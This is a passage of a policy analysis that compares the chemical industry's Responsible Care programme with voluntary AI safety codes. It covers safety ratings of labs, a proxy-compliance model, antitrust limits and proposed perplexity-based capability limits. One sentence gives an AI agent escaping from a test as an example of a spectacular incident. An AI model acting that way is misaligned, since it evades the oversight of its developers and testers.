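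Members then cleaned up more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside attention to companies that hadn't joined.

The difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately. The safer conclusion is that joining didn't make companies improve faster. A simple before-and-after comparison would have hidden this, because the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half.

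#### Allowing for who joined

If a company joins a code because it has trouble controlling pollution, the code shouldn't be blamed for the company's poor results. To account for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For instance, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the whole company to join, which would make a Dow plant in Louisiana a member for reasons unrelated to its own emissions.

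In an early version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants did no better than similar plants outside the programme. The plausible effect of membership ranged from a 2% reduction in air pollution per employee to a 12% increase. The final version, published in 2013 with more plants, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

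The main evidence on the other side comes from accident data. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. Their simpler comparison, which matched members with similar non-members, put the number prevented at 0.66.

Both results can be right. An explosion stops production and makes the news, so a company has its own reasons to prevent one, and advice from other members may help. Steady emissions cost the company much less. By analogy, an AI code might do more to prevent spectacular incidents, such as an agent escaping from a test, than to prevent harms spread thinly over millions of users.

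Companies in one industry also share a reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one chemical company's accident did less harm to other companies after the programme began. A shared reputation gives large firms a reason to help laggards, but it also lets laggards benefit from other companies' good names.

#### Adding outside certification

From 2005 the association required members to have independent certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010, and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136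 facilities either.

The audit criteria may explain this. Under the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification*, auditors assess whether a company has the required management system. That system can include excellent procedures for setting goals even if the goals themselves are easy to meet.

The White House accord has the same weakness, because each lab chooses the controls that its auditors check. The European code comes closer to measuring the result, because it usually requires outsiders to test the model itself. A regulator also backs the code. King and Lenox thought such backing might explain why a comparable programme in the American nuclear industry had worked better, since companies there knew the government could step in.

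### Safety ratings by type of developer

AI has no public record of harm like the one for toxic chemicals. The nearest substitute is the set of grades in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. A panel of experts assessed nine companies in six areas. The institute hopes that public comparison will counteract the pressure to put profits before safety.

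The scores below come from *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) and *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026). The last column refers to the European code for general-purpose models.

| Rank | Company | Score | European code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | Signed |
| 2 | OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | Signed |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | Signed by Google |
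| 4 | Meta | Between 0.65 and 2.01 | Refused |
| 5 and 6 | Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai | Between 0.65 and 2.01 | Not signed |
| 7 | xAI | 0.65 (F) | Safety chapter only |
| 8 | DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | Not signed |
| 9 | Mistral | 0.33 (F) | Signed |

The three highest-scoring companies all signed the code, but so did the lowest-scoring one. The four full signatories average 1.82, which rises to 2.32 without Mistral. Meta refused to sign but scored higher than Mistral and xAI.

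A developer's size doesn't clearly predict how well it did either. Mistral and DeepSeek have far smaller budgets than Google or Meta and came last, which fits the idea that safety work has fixed costs. But xAI also failed, despite enormous financial backing.

Changes over time are more informative than a single ranking. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta, which had rejected the code's safety chapter, had risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, while xAI, which had accepted it, had fallen from fourth to seventh. Two companies prove little, but this is not what one would expect if signing had a strong effect.

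Selection makes all these comparisons doubtful. A lab that already tests its models carefully gives up little by signing, so good scores among signatories may only show that careful labs were more likely to sign. Responsible Care attracted the dirtier companies, so selection can also make signatories look worse. The raters also chose well-known developers, leaving out the typical ten-person model maker.

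The grades depend partly on what a company publishes and whether it answers a survey. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of the eight companies returned the survey for the previous edition. A small developer with careful engineers but nobody to write policy documents would probably score badly. eWeek cautions that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform.

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported large differences in how models behave when they act as autonomous agents, with open-weight models faring worst. Open-weight models trail the leaders by three months, so the result supports the worry that followers are less careful. It doesn't isolate the effect of developer size, because large companies release open-weight models too.

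According to Axios, the index's reviewers found that four leading labs, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Three of the four have signed the European code. The race model would predict this retreat for labs with a small lead, since a lab that pauses alone may lose its place.

### Proxy compliance

A developer can also meet every visible requirement and leave much of the danger in place, which Burnat and Davidson call proxy compliance. In their model, a vendor makes its product just open enough to inspection to qualify for sale, because anything more would cost money and produce evidence against the vendor. A customer then decides how closely to monitor the product, and the regulator can punish only what someone can prove.

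The vendor's effort to reduce harm follows from the penalties it expects:

effort = (penalty ÷ cost of effort) × (exposure through ordinary evidence + exposure through independent audits),

up to the point where no harm remains. Ordinary evidence comes from the vendor's own disclosures and the customer's monitoring. A customer that can't easily switch suppliers has less reason to monitor, because it can do little with what it finds. The vendor knows this and makes less effort.

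In Burnat and Davidson's example, the product has a 60% chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing, and an effort of 0.6 removes all the harm.

| Setting | Vendor's effort | Remaining probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard, no independent audits | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is easier, no independent audits | 0.33 | 27% |
| Switching is easier, strong independent audits | 0.60 | 0% |

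The vendor is equally open to inspection in all three settings, so a buyer who looked only at its documents would see no difference. Audits help more than easier switching does. In the example, an audit exposure of about 0.42 is enough to remove all the harm even if customers can't switch. But the audits have to be independent, with real access and credible penalties. Mandatory incident reports and liability for actual harm would also raise the vendor's effort.

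The numbers are illustrative, and the model has only one vendor, so it can't show how rivals of different sizes would respond. In a hypothetical case where a checklist costs €600,000, a small model maker with a €1 million safety budget would have €400,000 left for finding and fixing faults, while a frontier lab with €100 million would have €99.4 million. If customers look only at the checklist, the small firm would have little commercial reason to spend even the €400,000.

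*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI at companies. Guidelines and documentation have become more common, and employees know more about the risks. But many still lack training and support from their managers, and the tools often don't fit their particular product. The reviewers urge regulators to favour real accountability over procedure. Their evidence comes mostly from interviews, which can show that employees feel unsupported but not how much harm results.

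A code therefore helps buyers reward safety only if following it is evidence of how safe the product is. Published test results that customers can reproduce would be better evidence than a developer's signature on the code.

### What competitors may agree on

In the race model, an obvious remedy is for all developers to agree on the same precautions. That is risky under American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. The law can allow joint standards that improve a product, and companies may generally lobby together for a new law. An agreement to test models in the same way is therefore easier to defend than an agreement to delay their release.

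On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. For subscribers, such an agreement would mean paying the same price for a worse product. The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies agreed with one another, since several executives can hold the same opinion independently.

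Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Smaller developers have reason to prefer published guidance to a waiver. A waiver could protect the largest labs from lawsuits by competitors they had excluded from their meetings. Those labs could agree on expensive methods, which might then become "best practice" under the European code. With guidance, a small firm could also check which meetings it can safely attend, when it might otherwise have to ask an antitrust lawyer.

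Companies in other industries have used safety standards to block competitors. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The proposal lost by four votes. Many local governments copied the association's code into law, so the vote kept plastic conduit out of buildings. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust law. A blanket antitrust exemption for AI safety standards could deny small developers that kind of protection.

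Antitrust law also weakens codes. King and Lenox note that it often limits how far an industry can punish members for breaking a joint agreement, which is one reason the chemical association relied on persuasion. A government regulator can impose penalties without that difficulty.

### Shared limits on capability

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more ambitious agreement on 30 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), labs would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

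OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's predictions of what comes next are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options.

If the limits depended only on capability, most smaller developers would be far below them and have little to do. Measuring perplexity takes little effort, because a developer only has to run its model on an agreed text that the model has never seen. A well-funded start-up with a frontier model and no revenue would face the same limit as Google, whereas the American state laws exempt it from their main duties.

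Once a mid-sized developer reached a limit, showing that its safeguards were adequate would probably cost it a larger share of its revenue than it would cost a frontier lab. However, frontier labs would reach the limit first, and if they published their evidence, the smaller developer might be able to reuse some of it.

Making the leaders wait at a limit would also let followers catch up, in about three months for a developer three months behind. That is good for competition if the follower has joined the agreement. If it hasn't, it can pass the leaders without proving anything, like the second team in the example where the rule binds only the leader. An agreement among the American labs would therefore depend on what Moonshot and other outsiders did.

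Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. This can make a model much better at a job without making it better at predicting text.

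The objection matters for smaller developers because many of them start from a downloadable model and do only this later training. Two firms could start with the same model, and therefore the same perplexity, and one could then train its copy to excel at hacking. A limit based on perplexity would treat both firms alike. That would keep costs low for firms that adapt models but miss some of the most dangerous adaptations.

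Broader tests would catch more of them and cost more. Regulators could use perplexity as a cheap first check and require the full tests only above a certain level, which would spare most small developers. But if Kaplan is right that labs can game the measure, some of the models that most need testing would avoid the full tests.

Someone would also have to decide whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. If the leading labs decided, a newcomer would need its competitors' permission to release a better model.
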